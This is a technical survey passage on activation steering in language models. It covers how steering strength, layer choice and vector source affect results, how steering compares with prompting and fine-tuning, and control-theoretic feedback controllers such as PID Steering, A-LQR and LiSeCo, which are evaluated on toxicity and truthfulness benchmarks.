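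Across 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between the trait score and the separation between examples for and against a behavior. The data fit any true correlation from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a weak relationship is possible, but not one strong enough to help choose directions in advance. The paper describes separation in one place as a gap between activations and in another as a gap between the trait scores of the two sets of examples, so it is unclear which one they tested.

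### Why the effect rises and then falls

Bas and Novak steered at strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the highest strengths.

Geometry explains much of this shape. In nearly all current models, each layer rescales the activation to a standard length before reading it, so the layer responds mainly to the activation's direction. Let r be the activation's length and c the cosine of its angle with a steering direction of length one. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, call c the concept score. A push of strength α changes it to

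c′ = (r·c + α) / √(r² + 2·r·c·α + α²)

The table applies this formula to an activation initially perpendicular to the steering direction (c = 0). The last column gives the cosine between the old and new activations, which measures how much of the original content reaches the next layer.

| Push, as a multiple of r | New concept score | Cosine with the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
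| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

A weak push hardly changes the next layer's input, but it still has some effect. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how far steering moved the probabilities of competing answers. They took steering vectors that produced 54% of a reference effect in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model, and shrank them about 77-fold and 26-fold. The effects fell to 0.7% and 1.7%. If the effects were exactly proportional to the push, they would have fallen to 0.7% and 3.2%, so the Qwen model did not suppress the weak push, and the Llama model suppressed perhaps half of it. Shifts this small rarely change which token scores highest, so weak pushes lose their effect largely when the model picks a word.

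At moderate strengths, the concept score is high enough to change the choice of words, and most of the original content remains. Beyond that, each increase adds less to the concept score and does more damage to the original content. Increasing the steering vector from three to six times the activation's length raises the concept score by only 0.04 but halves what is left of the original, including whatever the model had computed about the question and the sentence it was writing. Eventually the trait score falls too, because the text becomes too garbled to express a personality.

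Whether the target behavior eventually declines as steering gets stronger can depend on which layer is steered. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two Gemma 2 models toward hundreds of concepts. Only at the earlier layers they tested did the concept become more prominent and then less prominent as strength increased. At later layers, it became more prominent at nearly every increase in strength. Steering applied at a later layer passes through fewer layers before the model scores possible next words, so it can probably keep inserting the concept's vocabulary into an answer it has otherwise ruined. At every layer, stronger steering made the models worse at following the user's instruction.

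The position of the peak also depends on how well the direction was estimated. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that directions built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving as strength rose. Averaging over few examples leaves random error in the direction, and a larger α multiplies that error along with the rest of the direction.

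### Separating angle from length

The formula shows that the same α gives a different concept score at each token, depending on the activation's length and how far it already points toward the concept. This makes α awkward to use as a control. Activation lengths vary moderately in Llama and Qwen models and much more in Gemma.

Adding a vector also makes the activation longer, which is usually unintended. To test whether this matters, Aparin and Gaintseva compared methods that reach the same concept score at every token but leave the activation at different lengths. Suppose the target score is 0.7 and the activation starts at right angles to the direction. The added vector must then be 0.98 times as long as the activation, and adding it makes the activation 40% longer. A rotation reaches the same score without changing the length, but it shrinks the original content by 29%.

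In seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, linear probes detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well after all activations had been scaled to the same length as before. Probes given only the length did little better than chance. The concepts therefore lie in the angle of the activations, which had been the argument for steering by rotation.

Rotation nevertheless did more damage at high strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva measured damage partly by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts ordinary text badly. At a concept score of 0.7, rotation raised perplexity far more than the matched additive push did, and it lowered accuracy more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Lengthening the rotated activation by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed target-concept scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They tried no increase above 20%, so the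 best length may be greater.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. Another possible explanation is the rescaling inside the model, which gives the next layer the same input from a long activation as from a short one with the same direction. The layer then adds the same output to both, but that output turns the long activation less. The extra length may help by limiting how much the later layers, working from a distorted input, can change the activation's direction.

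Adding a fixed vector to each activation and then restoring its original length gave much lower perplexity than rotating every activation by a fixed angle, even though both methods preserve length and had the same average concept score. The methods spread the change differently across tokens, which affects the text but doesn't show up in the average concept score.

### How much depends on the settings

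Bas and Novak used layer 15 for everything, so a poor choice of layer could explain some of their weak results. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that this problem is common. Rank-1 steering adds a single direction at a single layer, and they think a useful direction often exists but takes effort to find. They searched over layers and strengths for 20 concepts, such as humor, sycophancy and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, on three models with up to 70 billion parameters. They scored each trial by averaging a concept rating and a coherence rating. Many combinations of layer and strength did well for some concepts, but for others a small change in either ruined the result.

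To narrow the search, Robertson and colleagues computed 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer, from activations at the last token of the prompt. They measured how closely these vectors agreed in direction by the average cosine between pairs. Layers with high agreement tended to steer well. A search restricted to the 15 layers with the highest agreement took 8.2 trials on average to get within 5% of its own best score, compared with 13.7 without the restriction. The final score hardly changed on average, but it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, in the worst case by 10.8 points out of 100.

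This may explain why separation did not help Bas and Novak. Two groups of activations can be far apart on average even if the individual differences between them point in many directions. Agreement between the differences is a more direct sign that one vector will fit them all.

Some difficulty remained after the search. Robertson and colleagues define a concept's granularity as

G = (average cosine between differences from the same question) / (average cosine between all differences)

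If the two averages are 0.6 and 0.5, G is 1.2, near the top of the range found on Gemma 3 27B. Different prompts then give fairly similar directions for "humorous" on any one question, but the direction changes from question to question, so a single averaged direction can only approximate it. Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score the search could find, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that score between concepts. Better settings can't remove this part of the problem, because the right direction depends on the model's starting state.

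How well a direction steers also depends on the text it comes from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the steering procedure fixed on three models and changed only where they read the activations used to build the vector. They counted a steered reply as a success if it showed the target behavior and stayed readable. The success rate was 0.198 when they averaged activations over the tokens of answers that displayed the behavior, and 0.476 when they read the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior, before the model had answered. They suggest that the most useful activations come from when the model is about to act, and that activations read afterward mostly reflect what it has said.

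Robertson and colleagues instead built their vectors from averages over the model's responses, because these steered better than vectors from the end of the prompt. This result conflicts less with that of Ye and colleagues than it seems to, because the responses that Robertson and colleagues averaged followed an instruction to show the behavior. When Ye and colleagues averaged over a prompt and its answer together, success was 0.426, close to their best figure. Their worst results came from answers with no instruction before them.

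So poor settings explain much of the apparent unreliability, but not all of it. Even with the best layer and strength for each condition, Ye and colleagues found that changing the source of the vector more than doubled the success rate. Their strongest condition in that comparison still failed more than half the time. That figure averages over several ways of constructing a vector, some of them weak, so a good method would do better. But even after a thorough search by Robertson and colleagues, some concepts scored well below others.

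### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting or retraining a model can also change its behavior. AxBench compares steering with both on 500 concepts drawn from a public list. Wu and colleagues gave the models ordinary instructions and used each method to try to work a concept into the replies. A language model gave each reply separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues tuned the strength of each steering method separately for every concept.

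| Method | What it does | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds one averaged direction | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds one direction learned without labels | 0.165 |

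ReFT-r1 and the usual method, difference-in-means, both steer by adding a single vector, but ReFT-r1 learns its vector by training on responses that contain the concept. It scored more than twice as high, so adding one vector can achieve much more than the usual method does. On the 2-billion-parameter model, ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at one of the two layers, scoring 0.633 against prompting's 0.698. On the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting improved to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored no higher than 0.630.

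AxBench may understate how well difference in means can work. Its positive and negative examples answer different questions, so unrelated content doesn't cancel out as it does in Panickssery and colleagues' matched pairs. AxBench also averages activations over all the tokens of texts that already contain the concept, with no instruction asking for it. This resembles the weakest condition in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

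*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) responds directly to the low score for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. A researcher has to know what these features mean to steer with them, so Jørgensen and Hansen labeled features by matching them to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several subjects, though prompting still did better.

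Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features with the clearest labels and screened them for signs that they would steer well, whereas Wu and colleagues had sampled concepts at random. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which were simpler. The result is therefore good evidence that some features steer well, but weak evidence about how well the average feature steers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

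Robertson and colleagues report results more favorable to steering. With a thorough search, steering matched or beat prompting for concepts with low granularity but remained clearly behind for those with high granularity. Prompting also had side effects under the same scoring. On Gemma 3 27B, prompts for sycophancy lowered coherence to about 60 out of 100, and prompts for apathy lowered it to about 46.

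Other researchers have changed how the push is applied. Some add a fixed direction only when a measurement crosses a threshold. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate network that takes an activation and a written description, such as "Be concise and harmless", and returns an edited activation. The edit can therefore vary with the starting activation, which concepts with high granularity seem to need. On three models, this method produced traits such as sycophancy more strongly than the fixed-direction methods did, counting only replies above a minimum level of coherence. Shi and colleagues did not compare it with prompting.

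### Whether the model computes from the intended state

All these scores measure outputs. Steering a model away from sycophancy might change its internal estimate of whether the user is right, or it might only make the model more likely to write words of disagreement. The difference shows up in the model's responses to later inputs, because its internal state determines those responses. Shih and colleagues tested this with a task in which they knew exactly what the later response should be.

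Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to read a series of moves and write out the state after each one. The state consists of a visible coordinate, which has four possible values and depends only on which moves occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. In one version of the task, moves combine like quaternions, a number system in which i times j is k but j times i is −k. The visible coordinate corresponds to the letter and the hidden bit to the sign.

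Shih and colleagues then took the token where the model had just written the hidden bit and changed its activation to encode the opposite bit, leaving the written token the same. If the model was computing from the edited bit, it should apply the next move to that bit. An edit that merely pushed the model toward a different answer would do so regardless of the next move. The model applied the next move to the edited bit in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in a version based on the symmetries of a square, compared with about 2% for equally constrained edits in random directions. When they kept the edit and swapped the next move, the answer changed to match. The edit did not work in models trained to give only the final answer, so the usable internal state came from training on the written steps.

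Shih and colleagues tested function vectors against this standard. A function vector is a steering direction made by averaging the outputs of the attention components that most help a model carry out a task. In the quaternion version, a function vector produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the direct edit. But at most 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation space where the direct edit had worked, so the two interventions changed the activation in mostly different ways. Later layers could still have converted one change into the other, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the function vector meets the standard.

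The next test used two ordinary word tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, either paired correctly or with the answers shuffled. The distance between the final-token activations in the two cases shows how far correct examples naturally move the model's activation at that layer. The median distance was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors that worked had lengths of 210.8 in Qwen and 20.2 in Llama, which are 77 and 26 times the median distances.

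Steering did not work by recreating the natural activation, since copying that activation into the run with shuffled examples had almost no effect when done at the steered layer alone. Copying it at that layer and every later one made the model choose the right answer on all 64 prompts, which is the reference effect for the percentages given earlier. The steering vector worked at the single layer by moving the activation much further than copying did.

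In Qwen, three other structured vectors of the same length, including a function vector for a different task, raised the right answer at least as much as the intended vector did. In Llama, only the intended vector had a large effect.

The figures of 77 and 26 don't apply to steering in general, because they come from one task and one layer per model, with a push at a single token. Panickssery and colleagues used pushes against sycophancy that were only about twice the natural gap, though they repeated the push at every token of the reply.

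The cancellation test asks whether the model turns the push into something of its own. Shih and colleagues added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. To first order, the layers in between turn a push αv into A·αv, where A is the product of their matrices. Subtracting αv leaves

A·αv − αv

which is exactly what those layers computed in response to the push. If they had quickly set up a lasting representation of the task, the effect would survive the subtraction. Across two models and four word tasks, it disappeared when the subtraction came early. It survived only when the subtraction came late, at depths where unrelated directions had also begun to affect the answer. The vector seems to work by remaining present through most of the network, not by setting a state that the model then maintains.

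In another test, Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The steering effect did not switch with the labels, and part of it still applied to the original word.

Producing the intended output is therefore not evidence that a steered model computes from the intended internal state. Mishra and colleagues had already shown that steered activations almost never match those produced by any prompt, but a small mismatch could be harmless. These experiments show that the mismatch can be large and can change how the model responds to what comes next. They don't show that all steering works this way, since applying a persona direction throughout a reply differs from applying a function vector once.

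For a behavior such as sycophancy, nobody knows the correct update rule, so an equally strict test isn't available. A weaker test, like Buchan's on true statements, is to change the situation and see whether the steered model responds sensibly. Buchan found that steering against sycophancy made the model agree less often with well-established facts. If the steering had made the model rely more on whether the user was right, the model would have kept agreeing with those facts.

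## Feedback controllers that act across a model's layers

Ordinary steering is open-loop, so it applies the same strength to prompts that need a large correction and prompts that need none. Several research groups have tried to fix this with controllers that treat layers as time steps, so that each layer can correct errors left by earlier layers. The groups disagree about which of these controllers use feedback, and the controllers' guarantees apply to the model's activations, not the text it generates.

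### Proportional, integral and derivative control

The standard feedback controller in engineering, used in everything from factories to robots, adds up a proportional, an integral and a derivative term, and is known as a PID controller. Let e(k) be the error at layer k, meaning the target value minus the measured one. The proportional term is a push of K·e(k), where the number K is the gain. Suppose that without steering the error would pass unchanged from one layer to the next, except that every layer adds a constant disturbance w. Under proportional control,

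e(k+1) = (1 − K)·e(k) + w

The table follows the error from a starting value of 1, with w = 0.2.

| Gain K | Error at the first five layers | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.70, 0.55, 0.48, 0.44 | Settles at 0.4 |
| 1 | 1, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | Settles at 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 1, −0.30, 0.35, 0.03, 0.19 | Oscillates, then settles at 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 1, −1.30, 2.15, −3.03, 4.74 | Grows without limit |

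The error settles at e = w/K, where w is the disturbance and K is the gain, and this is never zero. At zero error the controller would apply no correction, so the disturbance would bring the error back. A higher gain shrinks this offset, but between K = 1 and K = 2 the controller overcorrects and the error swings back and forth before settling. Above K = 2 the swings keep growing.

Integral action removes the offset by adding Kᵢ·s(k) to the push, where s(k) is a running sum of past errors, updated as s(k+1) = s(k) + e(k). The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, and at that point Kᵢ·s(k) alone cancels w. With K = 1 and Kᵢ = 0.5, the error goes 1, 0.2, −0.3, −0.4, −0.25, −0.05, 0.075 and on toward zero. It overshoots to −0.4 because the sum still contains the earlier positive errors, and only negative errors can reduce it.

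The derivative term is proportional to the change in the error since the previous layer. When the error is falling fast, this term weakens the push. With a derivative gain of 0.2, the largest overshoot in the example shrinks from 0.40 to 0.33.

### PID Steering

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common steering methods are proportional controllers. It defines the error at layer k as the difference-in-means vector r(k), which is the mean activation on prompts with the desired property minus the mean on prompts without it. Activation addition adds αr(k) to the activation, so the steering strength α acts as the gain. The paper's proportional controllers also include directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along r(k), and Mean-AcT, which computes r(k) at each layer after steering the earlier layers.

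To see how the average error changes, they approximate each layer by its Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate responds to each input coordinate. For a push u(k) this gives

r(k+1) ≈ Ā·r(k) − Ā·u(k) + w(k)

where Ā is the average Jacobian at that layer. If Ā is 1 and u(k) = K·r(k), this is the scalar example. The disturbance w(k) arises because prompts differ. Suppose two prompts have errors of 1 and 3, and the layer multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5. The average error is 2 and the average multiplier is 1, which predicts a new average of 2. The true value is (0.5 + 4.5)/2 = 2.5, so w = 0.5. This is a narrower kind of disturbance than a new user message, since it comes entirely from variation among the training prompts.

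The paper's first proposition is that proportional steering keeps the error bounded for a suitable gain but leaves an offset. If Ā and w settle to constant values, the error settles at

(I − (1 − K)·Ā)⁻¹ · w

which is nonzero whenever w is. The proof covers gains within 1/M of 1, where M is the most that any layer's average Jacobian can stretch an error. For M = 1 that allows any gain between 0 and 2, but for M = 5 only gains between 0.8 and 1.2. A real model has a few dozen layers with different Jacobians, so it may never reach a steady state.

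Integral action can cancel only the part of w that lies in directions a push can produce. Nguyen and colleagues also give a stability condition for the integral version, q + M·Kᵢ < 1, where q is the largest factor by which the error can grow per layer under proportional control. Their proof contains a sign error, and the condition doesn't guarantee stability. Suppose every layer halves the error and reverses its sign, with K = 1 and Kᵢ = 0.2. Then q = 0 and M = 0.5, so q + M·Kᵢ is 0.1 and the condition holds, but the running sum grows by about 9% per layer. The paper reports that layers in practice don't reverse the error along its initial direction, so this particular failure is unlikely.

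The algorithm goes through the model one layer at a time. At each layer it runs both sets of prompts, with all earlier pushes applied to the undesired set, and computes r(k). It then stores the vector

u(k) = K·r(k) + Kᵢ·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k−1))

and moves on. When the model later answers a new prompt, these stored vectors take the place of the usual steering vectors.

In a randomly initialized model with 150 layers, the error behaved as the theory predicts. Proportional steering left an offset, the integral term removed it but caused overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

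The main practical test used 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and a separate classifier scored the output. PID Steering lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama 3 8B. Most of this reduction came from the proportional term. Mean-AcT, which has only that term, reached 0.68% on Gemma and 1.21% on Llama, or 95% and 90% of PID Steering's reduction. The remaining differences between the two methods are about as large as the variation between runs.

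The size of the effect also depended on how toxicity was measured. It fell about eightfold on both models when scored by the classifier, but by factors of 4.6 and 3.4 when scored by Llama 3 8B Instruct. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama.

Skifstad and colleagues reran PID Steering while testing their own method and found a less consistent advantage. On Gemma 2 2B, 0.86% of continuations were toxic with PID Steering and 0.50% with Mean-AcT. The two methods were nearly equal on Llama 3 8B, and neither reduced toxicity on Qwen 2.5 14B. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, but these results suggest that the integral and derivative terms add little reliable benefit.

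### Whether PID Steering is closed-loop

Nguyen and colleagues describe PID Steering as closed-loop. Skifstad and colleagues object that it computes its control signals offline, which makes it open-loop in effect. The objection is right for the additive form, which measures nothing while the model answers a new prompt. Its feedback occurs while the algorithm builds the vectors, when each layer's push responds to the error left by earlier pushes, as measured on the training prompts.

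For example, if the training prompts have an average error of 3 at some layer and the gain is 1, the stored push is 3. A new prompt with no error still gets a push of 3, and one with an error of 8 is left with an error of 5. A controller that measured each new prompt's activation would push the first prompt by 0 and the second by 8.

Directional ablation subtracts (v·h)v from the activation h, where v is the steering direction scaled to length one. The amount subtracted depends on the current activation, so ablation is a feedback controller with a setpoint of zero. Grouping ablation with activation addition as "proportional control" hides this dependence, which is the one property that separates them.

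Skifstad and colleagues built Setpoint-PID to test feedback during generation. This PID controller measures the projection v·h at every layer and compares it with a setpoint. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it lowered toxicity from 3.26% to 0.60%, while toxicity was 3.52% with PID Steering. On Gemma 2 9B, toxicity was 0.20% with Setpoint-PID and 0.96% with PID Steering. The two methods differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and on Qwen 2.5 3B Setpoint-PID did worse than PID Steering and badly damaged the text. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because Setpoint-PID also tracks a single number, whereas PID Steering uses a whole vector.

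### Planning a push through the later layers

All these controllers react to the current error without accounting for how later layers will change the push. Skifstad and colleagues' main method, A-LQR, does account for this. It adapts the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from 1960 that finds the feedback gains that minimize the sum of squared deviations from the target, weighted by q, and squared pushes, weighted by r.

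LQR works backward from the last layer. Let aₖ be the factor by which layer k multiplies a deviation, and let Sₖ be the future cost of a deviation of size 1 at layer k. With only one dimension, the Riccati recursion that gives the gains is

Kₖ = aₖ·Sₖ₊₁ / (Sₖ₊₁ + r)

Sₖ = q + aₖ²·r·Sₖ₊₁ / (Sₖ₊₁ + r)

With aₖ, q, r and the final S all equal to 1, the last gain is 0.50, the one before it 0.60 and the one before that 0.62. Earlier layers get higher gains because an error there is also penalized at every later layer. If the penalty on pushes is ten times as large, the same three gains are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.21. The gains also depend on how each layer changes deviations. If the second-to-last layer multiplied them by 0.2, its gain would be 0.12 instead of 0.60, because the layer would remove most of the error by itself.

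In a language model, each layer's Jacobian replaces aₖ, and Kₖ becomes a matrix, which is 4,096 by 4,096 for Llama 3 8B. A-LQR treats the last token's activation as the state and steers only at that position.

The setpoints come from the difference-in-means vector at each layer. If μₖ is the vector's length and vₖ is the vector scaled to length one, the target projection onto vₖ is β\*ₖ = λμₖ, where the user picks λ. Multiplying by μₖ accounts for activations being larger at some layers than at others. Because μₖ is the difference between the average projections of non-toxic and toxic prompts, λ = 1 does not generally set the target to the non-toxic average. If non-toxic prompts had an average projection of 10 and toxic ones 7, μₖ would be 3, and λ = 1 would set a target of 3, below both averages. The user therefore has to find λ by trial.

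The control law is

uₖ = (β\*ₖ − vₖᵀzₖ)·Kₖvₖ

where zₖ is the activation entering layer k, and the model adds uₖ to that layer's output. The bracket is the measured error. Multiplying vₖ by the gain matrix turns the push toward a direction chosen with later layers in mind.

Since Kₖ and vₖ don't change while the model runs, Kₖvₖ is one fixed vector per layer. A-LQR therefore varies only the strength at each layer, and the first-order limit of one reachable dimension per layer applies to it too. Steering Llama 3 8B toward a single concept thus requires storing only 32 vectors, but Skifstad and colleagues store the full matrices, which take about 2 GB. Their implementation slowed the model from 47 to 34 tokens per second. Setpoint-PID, which has no gain matrices, was about as slow, so the matrices are probably not the main cause of the slowdown.

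### How far one set of gains carries over

Computing Jacobians is slow and takes a lot of memory. A-LQR therefore computes them once, at the average activations of the desired prompts, and uses the resulting gains for every prompt and token. This is reasonable only if a layer's Jacobian stays similar from prompt to prompt, a property Skifstad and colleagues call local linearity.

They sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored each pair from 0 to 1 by how closely their dominant directions matched. For prompts on unrelated subjects, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Similarity was well above chance but weakest in the middle layers, where researchers usually apply single-layer steering.

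The score also ignores which input changes cause each Jacobian's strongest responses, although a controller needs that information too. It compares only the output directions of those responses, so two Jacobians could score a perfect 1 and still respond to entirely different input changes.

Tests of tracking are more direct evidence. In these tests, an LQR controller moved one prompt's activations toward a reference trajectory, a series of layer-by-layer activations recorded from a different prompt. Tracking remained stable even when the reference came from computer code and the steered prompt was in Japanese. The linear approximation was less accurate on such prompts, so feedback presumably made up for some of the error.

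### The tracking bound and what it assumes

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the activations can stray from a reference trajectory. Writing δₖ for the deviation at layer k, they show that

‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖·‖δ₁‖ + Σ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖·(‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖²)

where the sum runs over all earlier layers i. The matrix Φₖ,ᵢ describes how much of a deviation at layer i survives to layer k when the controller is on. The term εᵢ is there because the reference is an average of many activations, and passing one layer's average through the model doesn't give exactly the next layer's average. Lᵢ measures how curved the layer's response is, and the bound assumes that the layers are smooth.

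If the controlled layers halve every deviation, εᵢ is 0.1, and curvature is negligible, the bound levels off at 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, the same offset as in the scalar example. A-LQR is a proportional controller with carefully chosen gains but no integral term, so a constant mismatch can leave a constant error.

The theorem assumes a push of −Kₖδₖ, which responds to the entire deviation from the reference. The controller that the researchers used responds only to the error along vₖ, one direction out of thousands, and leaves deviations at right angles to it uncorrected. Deviations therefore evolve by Aₖ − Kₖvₖvₖᵀ, where Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian, instead of the theorem's Aₖ − Kₖ. Some deviations may grow even if the theorem's matrix would shrink them all. A corollary about the projection also assumes that the reference is already at the setpoint, which is generally not true of average activations.

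In ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B, the deviation stayed within the bound at every layer. The researchers estimated Lᵢ from the largest value in a sample, so the value for an unusual prompt could be higher. The runs also tracked a full reference trajectory, as the theorem requires, so they are better evidence for the theorem than for A-LQR as used on toxicity.

### Toxicity, truthfulness and the cost to fluency

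The toxicity experiments cover eight models. Perplexity here measures how poorly another model, Mistral 7B, predicts the steered text, so a large rise suggests unnatural writing.

| Model | Toxic, unsteered (%) | Toxic, Setpoint-PID (%) | Toxic, A-LQR (%) | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 8.89 | 11.88 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 8.95 | 12.26 |
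| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.40 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 8.96 | 22.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 6.74 | 8.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 8.32 | 9.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 8.30 | 9.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 8.61 | 8.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.64 | 2.32 | 1.12 | 7.65 | 7.89 |

Skifstad and colleagues summarize the drop in toxicity as roughly 30-fold to over 50-fold, but their figures range from 5-fold on the largest model to 110-fold on the smallest. Perplexity rose by a third or more on the three smallest models and very little on the two largest. The effect carried over to a second set of prompts, taken from a collection of online comments. With the original steering directions, toxicity on Llama 3 8B fell from 7.18% to 0.24%.

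The advantage of planning through later layers over simple feedback is less clear than the table suggests. Another experiment tested both controllers on highly toxic prompts at the same values of λ. Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity more at each value up to 1.5, but at 2 most models' output broke down into repetitive text. With A-LQR, the output stayed mostly coherent up to 2.5. Comparing the two at equal λ isn't entirely fair, though, because A-LQR balances the error against the size of its pushes and is designed to stop short of the setpoint.

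Comparing settings with similar toxicity is fairer. On Gemma 2 2B, Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity to 0.4% with 58% of word pairs in the output unique, while A-LQR reduced it to 1.0% with 56%. Setpoint-PID also did better on Gemma 2 9B. A-LQR did better on Llama 3 8B (1.3% toxicity and 55% unique pairs, compared with 2.7% and 54% for Setpoint-PID) and was clearly better on the two Qwen models tested. Planning ahead seems to help on some models, mainly when the target is extreme. Unique word pairs are a crude measure of quality, since nonsense can score well.

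The truthfulness test used questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of answers judged truthful multiplied by the share judged informative. A-LQR raised it from 46.2 to 63.6 on Llama 3 8B and from 55.3 to 84.7 on Qwen 2.5 32B. Setpoint-PID scored 63.0 and 78.5 on the same two models. The steering directions came from the multiple-choice version of the same benchmark, so gains on unrelated questions may be smaller.

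This improvement came with a drop in MMLU accuracy of about 7 points on both of the larger Qwen models (14B and 32B), though accuracy was unchanged on Llama 3 8B. A-LQR's cost function penalizes large pushes but has no term for preserving general knowledge or other abilities.

### Controllers that use probes or learned values

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, introduced a controller called LiSeCo, which acts only when a probe detects a problem. They trained a linear probe at every layer to estimate the probability that a text is toxic. If the estimate exceeds a threshold p, LiSeCo adds the smallest vector that brings it down to p, and otherwise it does nothing. With w as the probe's direction and x as the activation, that vector is

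θ = (ln(1/p − 1) − w·x) / ‖w‖² · w

For a threshold of p = 0.1, w·x has to be at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If an activation has w·x = 0.5, which the probe rates as 38% likely to be toxic, steering raises w·x by 1.7. The threshold and the activation determine the steering strength, so nobody has to choose it.

LiSeCo solves a separate problem at each layer and ignores what later layers do to the push. The original plan was to choose the pushes for all layers together, as A-LQR does, but that would have slowed generation too much. LiSeCo guarantees exactly that the probe's output at each layer is at most p, but only right after the push at that layer.

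Two other methods learn to predict whether an activation will lead to a good or bad outcome. Kong and colleagues' RE-Control (2024) trains a value function, a network that predicts from the hidden state how desirable the outcome will be, and follows its gradient to adjust the activations during generation. Karnik and Bansal (2025) try to detect misalignment before it appears in the text by applying reachability analysis, a control theory method for finding the states from which a system will end up somewhere unsafe. Skifstad and colleagues criticize both methods for needing large datasets, computationally intensive training and extra computation during generation.

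| Method | What it measures while the model runs | When it acts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID Steering | Nothing, in the additive form | At every layer, with stored vectors | A bounded average error over training prompts, for linearized layers |
| Setpoint-PID | Projection on the steering direction | At every layer | Nothing proved |
| A-LQR | Projection on the steering direction | At every layer, for each new token | A bounded deviation, for a version that feeds back the whole activation |
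| LiSeCo | A probe's estimate of toxicity | At layers where the estimate exceeds p | A probe reading of at most p right after the push |
| RE-Control | A learned value of the hidden state | During generation | Nothing stronger than the accuracy of the learned values |
| Latent reachability | A learned estimate of where generation is heading | Before unsafe text appears | Nothing stronger than the accuracy of the learned estimate |

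### From a projection to a behavior

The bounds for PID Steering, A-LQR and LiSeCo apply only to activations within one forward pass. Skifstad and colleagues suggest modeling the random choice of each token as a disturbance, but the tested version of A-LQR doesn't include this. Even a perfect bound on the projection would therefore not determine the content of a response after a hundred tokens.

Holding a projection at its setpoint also doesn't keep the concept score constant. A projection of 5 gives a score of 0.5 for an activation of length 10 but 0.25 for one of length 20.

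LiSeCo provides the clearest test of whether behavior changes along with activations. The probes were about 86% to 90% accurate on labeled comments, and their readings stayed below p during steering, as the math guarantees. If the probes had captured toxicity correctly, the share of toxic continuations should also have stayed below p. According to an outside classifier, it did on Mistral 7B but not on Llama 3 8B or Pythia 6.9B. The probes' scores correlated with the classifier's at 0.38 on Mistral, 0.20 on Llama and 0.06 on Pythia, where the correlation could have been due to chance. Lowering p still made toxic text less common, but p was not a reliable limit on how often it appeared. The test was small, with 25 to 37 continuations per model that would have been toxic without steering.

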